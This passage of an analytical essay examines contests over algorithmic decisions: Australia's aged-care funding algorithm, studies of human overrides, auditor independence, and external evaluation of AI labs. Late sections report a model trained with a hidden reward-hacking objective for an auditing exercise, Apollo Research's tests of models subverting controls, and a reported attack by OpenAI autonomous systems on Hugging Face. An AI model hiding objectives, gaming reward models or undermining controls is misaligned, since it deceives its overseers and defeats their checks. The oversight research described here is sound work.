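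Critics had little chance to object beforehand. HelloCare (2026), an aged-care news site, reports that officials consulted neither providers nor advocates before removing the override. The department's secretary confirmed that nobody had tried out the final version of the algorithm before the launch. An outside body had checked the data used to build it, but according to The Nightly's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies*, no independent clinicians had checked its results. Some people had been involved much earlier. Later that June, HelloCare (2026) reported a critic's complaint that the working group had meant to build a tool that took account of assessors' notes and adjustments.

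Different kinds of organisations objected to the tool after its launch. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* (2026) reported that Ageing Australia, which represents providers, had collected more than 150 examples of results it considered wrong. MND Australia's *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) warned that an investigation limited to complaints would miss faults in the algorithm itself. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate Inquiry* (July 2026) named flaws in the tool among several features of the programme that were speeding up older people's decline.

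Another criticism concerns the 11 clinical questionnaires that assessors can draw on. Each has been validated separately, but that does not guarantee an accurate overall result because, as Aged Care Insite's *New aged care algorithm under investigation by ombudsman* points out, their errors compound when they are combined. If each gave the right answer 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 11 would be right in only 57% of cases. This calculation exaggerates the problem, since assessors rarely need all 11 and one wrong answer may not change the funding class.

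People who disagree with their class can ask the department for a review. Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, counts 989 requests between November 2025 and early June 2026, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the old system. The department had finished 606 of them:

| Outcome | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Department kept the decision | 92 | 15% |
| Department changed or cancelled it | 132 | 22% |
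| Applicant withdrew | 215 | 35% |
| Request had no legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| Not accounted for in the published figures | 65 | 11% |

Of the 224 requests that clearly ended in a ruling, 59% succeeded. In the spring, the department had finished only 181 reviews, 24 of which had led to a different decision. Sam Rae, the minister responsible, said in March that there had been about 800 complaints out of 180,000 assessments, or less than half a per cent. As with the appeals against Medicare Advantage insurers, we cannot tell from the number of complaints how many decisions were wrong.

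A review may also repeat the original mistake, as in the South African grant appeals. The law sets the criteria for each class, so a reviewer can correct a wrongly recorded answer but cannot change the weight the formula gives it.

The department's main defence is consistency. Greg Pugh, a senior official, told the Senate inquiry that under the old system people with similar needs received very different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Nationally, 20% to 25% of home care packages were at the highest level, but in some places as many as 60% were. Real differences in need are unlikely to explain a gap that large. Pugh also cited A$4 billion in unspent package funds as a sign that some people had received more than they needed. This is less convincing, because people may leave money unspent when they cannot find a carer.

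An algorithm treats similar answers alike, which is an advantage when assessors vary so much. But it will also consistently underfund people whose needs the questions capture badly. The department could have kept overrides and required a written reason for each one, which would have shown where assessors were too generous and where the formula was failing. Officials told the Senate that they did not know how often assessors had challenged a result.

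Public pressure has produced several partial changes. In June 2026 the government created a priority route for people with motor neurone disease. From 29 June, the officials who approve assessments could send them back for correction, according to The Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. This helps when someone has made a mistake or left something out. But an assessor who thinks the formula is wrong can change the result only by entering less accurate answers. If many do this, the department's data will make the algorithm look better than it is.

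On 2 July the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, over the government's opposition. The Greens' *Labor's failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026) notes that the government had that morning offered human intervention in "outlier" cases. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that Rae promised the government would develop its own mechanism. By late October the bill had not become law, and assessors still had no authority to replace the algorithm's result.

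By then the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, had finished an inquiry that began in April. The Australian Human Rights Commission had welcomed the inquiry and called for human oversight in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026). EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) summarises the findings, published on 26 October. The Ombudsman concluded that the department had administered the system unreasonably and had not followed two recommendations of the Robodebt royal commission, on explaining automated decisions and independently auditing them. The Ombudsman recommended letting officials substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests.

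The department replied that it had improved the algorithm using the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25. The Ombudsman pointed out that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and an earlier law. The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct, so neither side has shown how often it is wrong.

The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, but the Ombudsman could not yet tell whether outsiders could reproduce its results. The department has noted the recommendation on overrides but has not adopted it. A review route for exceptional circumstances should open in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms is due in the first half of that year. Until then, the algorithm's result remains final for most people's funding.

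### Participation-washing

In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Mona Sloane, Emanuel Moss and colleagues warn against "participation-washing", by analogy with greenwashing. An organisation asks affected people for their views, often without paying them or recognising this as work, then uses their involvement to make a system look legitimate without giving them any power over it. Sherry Arnstein made a similar complaint about American city planning in 1969. She ranked forms of participation on a ladder of eight rungs and called the middle ones tokenism, including one where citizens may advise but officials still decide.

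Amsterdam's council was on that rung. The city followed the advice that suited its plan, removing some variables, and rejected the rest. The removals also helped less than they seemed to, since the first model still failed the bias tests without those variables. In its public register entry, the city described the model's advantages and listed its impact assessments, but did not mention that the council had advised it to stop.

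The charge fits less well in other respects. City staff explained the model in detail, and the council was free to refuse its approval in writing. The council formally recommended abandoning the project, which made the consultation of little use as publicity. The city also gave journalists the model and helped them test it, which an organisation interested only in appearances would have avoided.

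Defenders of consultation argue that limited influence is better than none. The account on openresearch.amsterdam credits the council with a crucial role because it identified variables that could discriminate, and the developers removed them before the pilot. The council's concerns also resembled those that elected councillors later raised. The defenders' argument is plausible, but the resemblance does not show that the council influenced the councillors. De Zwart's recommendation and the pilot's results came much closer to the decision, and Groot Wassink gave the risk of discrimination as his reason, not the objection to scoring people at all.

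Critics with limited influence can still leave a useful record. The council's letter put an objection in writing 20 months before the project ended, so the city could not later call it hindsight. The Royal Statistical Society's statement of 6 August served the same purpose. In Australia, providers and advocates had no comparable chance to object before the override was removed, so their arguments became public only after people had begun receiving the results.

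Taking part can also have drawbacks for critics. If the two statisticians had signed Ofqual's agreement, they might have improved the model, but Ofqual could have cited their involvement while they kept silent about how it made its choices. Refusing left the society free to criticise but with no influence on the design. The experts who signed made a defensible choice too, since somebody had to advise on a method that would grade hundreds of thousands of students within months. The terms on which outsiders may publish therefore affect whether good critics will take part.

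The Australian case suggests a less obvious form of participation-washing. Assessors and experts helped develop a tool that allowed for human judgement, but the government later removed that feature. When the department defends the result by citing trials and consultations, it is relying on people's involvement in the earlier version. Consulting them again before the change would have cost little compared with the reviews, inquiries and legislation that followed.

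### How far the comparison goes

These cases cannot show how often critics are right. All three are well documented because something went wrong. There may be no pilot, investigation or newspaper story to study if an agency drops a bad model after critics object in a meeting, or if critics predict a disaster that never happens. A fair estimate would need a list of objections recorded before launch, including those against systems that later worked well.

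The cases also do not isolate the effect of consultation. Smart Check probably did less harm than the A-level model, but the two were used on very different scales. Amsterdam tried Smart Check on about 1,600 applications, with several employees checking each flagged one, while Ofqual graded a whole country at once. A small pilot with no consultation might have limited the harm just as well. Ofqual also had five months and no way to test its model on students who had never sat the exams, so it could not easily have copied Amsterdam's approach.

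When an algorithmic system fails, its replacement is not necessarily better. Amsterdam returned to caseworkers, who were also biased, and England's replacement gave students inflated grades. If Australia restores the override, the variation between assessors that the department complained about may return.

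## Do decisions improve when people can overrule the system?

The Australian officials who stopped assessors from overruling the funding algorithm said they wanted consistent decisions. Research on overrides elsewhere partly supports them. Critics who are right about a system's faults can still make its results worse by overruling it case by case.

A challenge serves as information if somebody records and checks it before deciding whether to change anything, and as a veto if it changes the outcome by itself, as an override does.

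Suppose the benefits office lets caseworkers cancel 200 of the model's 1,000 flags and investigate 200 unflagged claims instead. If they choose at random, the cancelled flags will include about 30 serious errors and the replacements only about three, so the office will find 123 serious errors instead of 150. Flagged claims are nine times as likely as unflagged ones to contain a serious error, so caseworkers need to know a lot to choose better than the model. But if 120 of the 200 cancellations mention the rules on irregular earnings, the office has learned where to look for a fault, even though the overrides led it to find fewer errors.

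### Hiring managers and bail judges

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that recruited for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could hire whomever they liked. An exception meant that a manager hired someone while a better-rated applicant was not hired. The data covered 445 managers and 91,000 people hired after testing began. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. An increase of one standard deviation in exceptions was associated with 6% to 7% less time in the job. Turnover was expensive for these firms because half of those who left did so within 99 days, after weeks of paid training.

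A manager might make an exception because that month's green applicants were weak, so the researchers looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over but who started work in a later month. Greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, though that estimate is imprecise. Yellows and greens passed over in favour of reds stayed 12% to 14% longer than those reds. Managers who made many exceptions did not seem to be choosing faster workers who would leave sooner, since their recruits produced no more per hour in the firms that measured it.

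The researchers could not see job offers, so a manager whose green applicants had all declined offers would look like one who had ignored the test. The pattern held in months with at least as many green applicants as hires, which makes declined offers a less likely explanation. But nobody assigned discretion at random, and managers who made many exceptions may have differed in other ways.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. A points-based tool estimated the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again before trial. Judges overrode 12% of its release recommendations and 54% of its detention recommendations.

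A strict judge who releases only the safest defendants will usually see little misconduct, whatever the judge's skill. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

effect of a judge's discretion = misconduct rate among people the judge released − misconduct rate among people the algorithm would have released

On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Roughly 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges chose their overrides no better than chance.

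### Outcomes nobody sees

The last term in that formula is hard to measure because a detained defendant has no chance to miss court. Take an invented judge and an algorithm that would each release 80 of the same 100 defendants:

| | Defendants | Later misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Both would release | 70 | 9 |
| Only the judge would release | 10 | 3 |
| Only the algorithm would release | 10 | Unknown |
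| Both would detain | 10 | Unknown |

The judge's misconduct rate is 12 out of 80, or 15%. The algorithm's could be anything from 9 out of 80 (11%) to 19 out of 80 (24%), so the records cannot show which did better.

Angelova and colleagues got around this by using the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases roughly at random. Lenient judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, so their records show roughly what would have happened if stricter colleagues had done the same. The researchers extrapolated the trend across judges to a hypothetical judge who released everyone below that score. The 90% figure depends on this extrapolation, though several ways of doing it gave similar results. Simple bounds that ignored the rota allowed for anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

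Agencies without such a rota have fewer options. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains only a range of possible answers when the decision-maker sees things that the algorithm does not. Getting a single answer requires assuming, among other things, that people with the same recorded details would behave alike on average, whether or not the decision-maker had selected them. This comes close to assuming that the decision-maker's extra knowledge is useless, when the study is meant to test whether it is useful.

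### Child protection workers

Overrides worked better at the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, where a tool scores reported families to help staff decide whom to investigate. A software fault made the tool display some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared these with the scores it should have shown, using 11,802 calls. Although workers needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss a case labelled for mandatory investigation, they sent only 66% of labelled cases for investigation, and 57% of those labelled by mistake.

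Workers were better at noticing scores that were too low. When the score they saw was between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of families for investigation if the true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose displayed score had been too low, but for only 15% of the others in that range.

The workers could look up the correct records, which the faulty software had misread, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. Their success shows that people can catch a data error when they have the right data, but not that they would catch a bad premise. De-Arteaga and colleagues defined the correct score as whatever the model would have produced with the right inputs, so if the model is wrong to treat foster care placement as a stand-in for harm, the "correct" score is wrong too.

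These three studies concern fairly simple tools, and their data end by early 2020. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) provides more recent and stronger evidence from a randomised trial of a similar child-protection tool in another US county, with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five workers could consult a risk score for some families, chosen at random, and were free to ignore it. Children in those families later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

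The teams investigated high-scoring children no more often than before, so following the score does not explain this result. Their notes suggest that seeing a summary of the family's history left them more attention for recent changes at home. Grimon and Mills think the workers also considered how much another investigation would help, whereas the model predicted how much risk a child faced. A family that the agency already knows well may have a high score but gain little from another visit.

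The trial randomised access to the score, so it shows that workers do better with a score than without one. It did not test the power to overrule the score, because making a group obey the algorithm was legally and practically impossible. The researchers' simulations suggest that full automation, or compulsory investigation above a certain score, would have done worse than workers using the tool. The simulations are useful evidence against the pessimistic reading of the hiring and bail studies, but weaker evidence than the trial itself.

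### Do human overseers prevent discrimination?

People may be worse at catching discrimination than at catching wrong data. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany for *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a study by the European Commission's research centre. Each chose between applicants in 12 pairs, some without help and others with recommendations from one of two kinds of model. The "fair" kind ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" kind used them and favoured men and Germans.

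Participants followed the generic and fair models equally often, so the generic model shifted their choices against women and Italians. This happened even though the researchers had warned them that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate, according to the team's conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The fair model reduced gender bias but left nationality bias in place, since participants still applied their own preferences. Pay may have influenced participants, who earned more if the applicant they chose performed well and so had a reason to follow any recommendation that seemed accurate. Real recruiters face similar pressure, and those the team interviewed tended to put their employer's interests before their own idea of fairness.

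Recruiters produced the fairest candidate lists when they reviewed an AI system's suggestions first and then searched for more candidates themselves, according to *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026). The study analysed 58,765 vacancies handled between 2023 and 2025 by Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Recruiters could begin with the AI's list or go straight to searching the CV database. The study measured fairness by comparing how often qualified men and qualified women were selected. Recruiters working without the AI also produced fairer lists than the AI did alone.

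Recruiters decided when to look at the AI's list, often according to the industry or how hard the job seemed to fill, so the vacancies where they looked at it may not be comparable with the rest. Jobindex also hid candidates' names, photographs and gender from recruiters, while the European experiment showed gender and nationality. This could explain much of the difference between the studies, and it suggests that the information an overseer sees may matter more than whether there is an overseer.

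### What makes an override useful

In the bail study, the judges who beat the algorithm overrode it about as often as the others and for similar-looking defendants. They differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. When surveyed, the stronger judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money problems, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants soon after hearing that someone else on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. So extra information helps only if people use what is relevant and ignore what isn't.

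The bail judges also had a single legal objective, preventing misconduct before trial, so researchers can call most of their overrides mistakes. Child protection workers have to weigh risk, the harm of an unnecessary investigation, and the good a visit might do. Researchers would have missed the fall in injuries if they had judged the teams in Grimon and Mills's study only by how closely their choices matched the risk of foster care.

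An overseer who has already seen a recommendation is no longer fully independent. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports an experiment in which recommendations changed how much evidence people required before deciding, but not their accuracy. Experts were more accurate than novices but just as susceptible to this shift. An agency that checks only accuracy would not notice that its reviewers had adopted the system's standard of proof.

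Requiring people to give reasons might filter out weak overrides, but it might equally discourage good ones. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30% to 40%. One explanation is that they made leniency less risky for judges, who could point to the recommendation if something went wrong. Public scrutiny can also lead judges to follow recommendations more often without improving their decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova and colleagues found that judges facing re-election followed detention recommendations much more often just before the vote, with little change in misconduct by defendants.

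Allegheny's workers made some good overrides even though they needed a supervisor's approval. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not vary that rule, so they could not tell whether it helped. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend letting users justify their overrides, giving them guidance on when to override, and monitoring the results. Letting users justify overrides seems sensible mainly because the agency can check a written reason later.

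When people choose which decisions to question, they may not choose the worst ones. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites research by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to step in when a recommendation was among the least accurate. If that is common, an agency should choose some cases for review at random instead of relying on staff to notice the bad ones.

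### Green's case against human oversight

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, thinks the common faith in overrides does harm. His paper *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stressed human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that these policies require something people mostly cannot do. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then expects the same staff to catch its mistakes.

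Green argues that promising human oversight makes people more willing to accept a flawed system and shifts the blame when it fails. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they kept their discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that the score is pointless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, it needs a better safeguard than the discretion of judges who may misuse it. In Detroit, the police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work for a wrongful arrest that followed a false facial recognition match. The department's leaders had chosen to use the software, which the chief had admitted was wrong 96% of the time.

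Green concludes that if officials trust an algorithm only if people frequently override it, they should improve it or stop using it. He would require an agency to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and to get public approval before using it.

The child-protection studies are the best evidence against Green's claim that people cannot do the job of oversight. Green acknowledges the Allegheny result and accepts that better design could help, for instance by asking people for a preliminary decision before showing them the recommendation. But he doubts that design or training can solve the whole problem. The newer trial weakens the case for his pessimism about teams that have good information of their own, though the European experiment supports it on discrimination.

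Frequent overrides also don't always mean that a tool is bad. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the Allegheny score covers only one of the things a worker must consider, so a worker can trust it and still decide against it. Green counters that people give too much weight to whatever an algorithm emphasises, often without realising it. Both could be true, and an agency would have to find out which effect is larger among its own staff.

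A more practical objection is that redesign takes time, and someone with the wrong care funding today needs a correction before the next version of the formula. Green does not suggest leaving the algorithm in charge without a human, so his argument lends little support to the Australian government, which did exactly that. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) adds that people debating oversight concentrate on the official using the system and pay too little attention to whether the person being judged can question the decision.

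### Override, second review or redesign

An immediate override makes most sense when somebody can show that the system has a fact wrong or lacks an important one. At the benefits office, a caseworker with payslips that contradict the recorded earnings should be able to correct the record and cancel the flag. The payslips are easy to check, and making the claimant wait would gain nothing.

Objections that rest on judgement need a second opinion, because the bail and hiring studies suggest many such overrides are mistakes. A caseworker who thinks a claimant "seems honest" could pass the file to a colleague who sees neither the score nor the first opinion. The office can also set different rules for overriding high scores and low scores. Allegheny requires approval to drop a high-scoring case but not to investigate a low-scoring one, which suits an agency that fears missing a child in danger.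 A benefits office more worried about needless investigations might do the reverse.

When many people object for the same reason, the office should consider changing the system, since individual overrides help only those claimants whose caseworker spots the problem. Frequent objections alone do not justify a change, however. Bail judges rejected more than half of the recommendations to detain, and most of those judges would have done better to follow the algorithm. The office could investigate a random 100 of the claims whose flags caseworkers had cancelled. If 15 contained serious errors, the same rate as among all flagged claims, the caseworkers would have done no better than chance. If only three did, the caseworkers probably knew something that was missing from the model, and the office should find out what. The investigators would need to understand the rules on irregular earnings, or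 they would count correct cancellations as mistakes.

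## How much independence and access do challengers need?

The benefits office could hire outsiders to check whether caseworkers were right to cancel flags, since its own investigators may have misread the rules. But outsiders depend on the office for files, often for their pay, and sometimes for permission to publish, so their judgement may not be independent.

### Who selects and pays

Auditors who want another contract have a reason to be lenient with the organisation that awards it. Some of the best evidence comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. In 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported a two-year experiment there. For about half of 473 plants, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had engineers repeat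 some of their measurements. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report compliance, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

The experiment changed selection, payment and checking together, so it cannot show which mattered most. Also, nobody can remeasure the fairness of a benefits model the way an engineer can remeasure smoke, so an auditor has more room to judge the model generously, and others will find it harder to prove that the auditor did so.

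In early December 2026 the White House announced deadlines it had agreed with six companies, which The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that January dates for control standards and board reviews will follow. The accord is not binding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Even if all six comply, they will be hiring their own auditors, much as Gujarat's plants did before the experiment.

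METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI models, accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies have given it access to their models and let it use them for free (METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*). By contrast, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the company and the consultancy Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for evaluation. Faculty, the Accenture business that argues for automated red teaming, will lead the work. Anthropic acknowledged that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

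Evaluators that refuse fees can still have other ties to the companies they evaluate. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not independent enough, quoting its own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties might have to step aside. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Companies do turn evaluators away. In *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, Ruberry (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute in September 2026.

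METR has sharply criticised Anthropic since Gyges wrote, so these ties have not silenced it. But outsiders cannot know whether it would have been harsher with less to lose. Stricter independence can also exclude people with the needed expertise, because few people can assess an advanced AI model and many of them have worked with the companies that build such models. Similarly, a regulator that assigned auditors to benefits offices at random might send someone who knew statistics but not benefit law.

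### What challengers can see

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four main kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it could reveal at the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Can enter claims and see the results | The model flags a claim when the claimant becomes self-employed |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as probabilities | Self-employment raises scores even when the flag stays the same |
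| White-box | The whole model, which the auditor can inspect and retrain | Which details drive the score, including combinations nobody thought to try |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and internal test results | Past investigators' findings contradict the regulations |

Suppose the office flags claims that score 0.60 or more, and changing a claimant's status from employee to self-employed raises the score from 0.35 to 0.55. Testers who see only flags will record no difference. In the earlier test with 200 matched pairs, the flag stayed the same in 164, and the score could have shifted like this in any of them.

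White-box access also makes searching faster. An auditor can calculate a gradient, which measures how much a small change in each input would change the output, instead of trying the changes one at a time. If the claim form has 50 fields, an auditor could vary 1,225 different pairs and more than two million sets of five. A computer can test all of these on a small scoring model, but nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs to a language model. Casper and colleagues add that testers who can only query a system cannot study its parts separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, they may not know whether the model refused or a filter blocked the reply. A developer who knows the tests in advance can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

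*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. Auditors can use queries to see how the actual system behaves, the same methods work on any kind of model, and the developer reveals less. This is compatible with Casper's paper, since the minimum access an audit needs may still not be enough. Three of Casper's co-authors worked at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models and benefits from deeper access, but the limits of black-box access they describe are real.

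Outside-the-box access probably matters most for finding hidden assumptions. A benefits adviser with the case files could spot the investigators' misreading without knowing how the model works, whereas someone inspecting the model's internals would see nothing wrong. Claimants who go to court also need evidence that is not in their decision letters.

The timing of auditors' access also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests run just before release could not have caught some recent incidents, because the problems arose much earlier in development. Its main example is an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Likewise, an auditor who first sees the benefits model on launch day can test its accuracy but has missed the meeting where officials decided against rewriting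 the rent question.

Secrets can leak from every organisation that has access. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier that year. In March, attackers stole a key to public AI models and used a substantial amount of credit, and in May attackers tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it called the incidents near-misses and spent more on security. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run tests through an interface that prevents copying, or work in a secure room, with legal penalties for leaks. A benefits office would also have to protect claimants' bank details, so it might remove names and let auditors read the files only on its premises.

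### A search for a planted flaw

In 2025 Anthropic reported an exercise that gave auditors different levels of access. Its researchers had trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to get high scores from the software that grades a model's answers during training. The model learned about invented quirks in that software, such as higher scores for recipes that include chocolate, and began to exploit them. Four teams that did not know about the objective then had three days to investigate the model. Three of them could examine its internals and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only query the model and did not find it.

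This fits the argument for deeper access, but four teams is a small sample. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, the team with the least access still had a one in four chance of being the one that failed. The successful teams had both the internals and the data, so the exercise does not show which an auditor needs more.

Organisers who plant a flaw can tell when a team misses it. But Anthropic had created this flaw partly by training the model on documents about the grading software's quirks, so a team could find those documents by searching the data. The benefits office has no document that describes its investigators' mistake. The teams also knew they were in an audit exercise, which gave them a reason to keep looking. And Anthropic could plant only a flaw that somebody had thought of, whereas builders are unaware of their hidden assumptions. So success in such an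 exercise is weak evidence that auditors would find a real flaw. Failure is more informative, because a team that misses a flaw with written traces will probably miss one without them.

### What private evidence changed

Two METR reviews from late 2026 show how an outsider can change their opinion after seeing private material. Both concern Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, in which the company assessed the dangers of its own models.

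Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developers did not intend, was low. They read the internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public one. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training would prevent it. The withheld examples made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

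They therefore accepted Anthropic's conclusion, but for less reassuring reasons. If a model is safe because it is weak, the next model may not be safe, whereas good monitoring might continue to work. A reader who saw only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss this difference.

The other review covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In the public version of its Risk Report, Anthropic put the speed-up below a factor of two, which was probably true but could equally have described a factor of 1.2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated from private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's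 Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In both cases, private evidence made the company's position look weaker. Two reviews of one company are too few to show that this is typical. Anthropic also chose to share the material, and a company with more damaging evidence might not have.

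### What challengers may publish

Challengers who have seen confidential evidence usually cannot publish all of it. The organisation may have the right to veto their report, remove passages or delay publication.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. It wanted evaluators to see the information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions instead. Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's reports but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. These include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to the Ukrainian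 news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised something similar in September. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The agreements let OpenAI redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) and set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will analyse models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work, though he considers all four organisations good choices.

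The other two assessors published their terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four months of work on whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of some of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce is not being paid, but OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access.

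| Assessment | Scope | What the company can remove | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic and colleagues on Anthropic | One section of the internal Risk Report | Any part | Anthropic could veto the whole review |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Models, safety practices and risk management | Information in narrow, preset categories | No veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert controls, and whether anyone would notice | Confidential information, but not findings just because they are unfavourable | Needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof to publish what employees say |
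| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected alignment tests | Intellectual property and other non-public information, on request | No published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

A company's formal rights over a review are a poor guide to how much the public will learn. Anthropic could have vetoed the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but it removed nothing. In a deeper study of Anthropic's research speed-up, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that study, a broader right than the preset categories it had announced in October. The deeper study also gave METR more confidential information to protect.

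Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks this is a serious problem because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. People can rely on an accountant's report that a company's books are in order because they know what the accountant checked. When experts still disagree about what to check, outsiders need the evidence to argue about the method. This argument is convincing, although publishing the details of a training technique could help a less careful developer. A benefits office has a weaker case for secrecy because it has no competitors and could publish how it defined an error while withholding details that would help people cheat.

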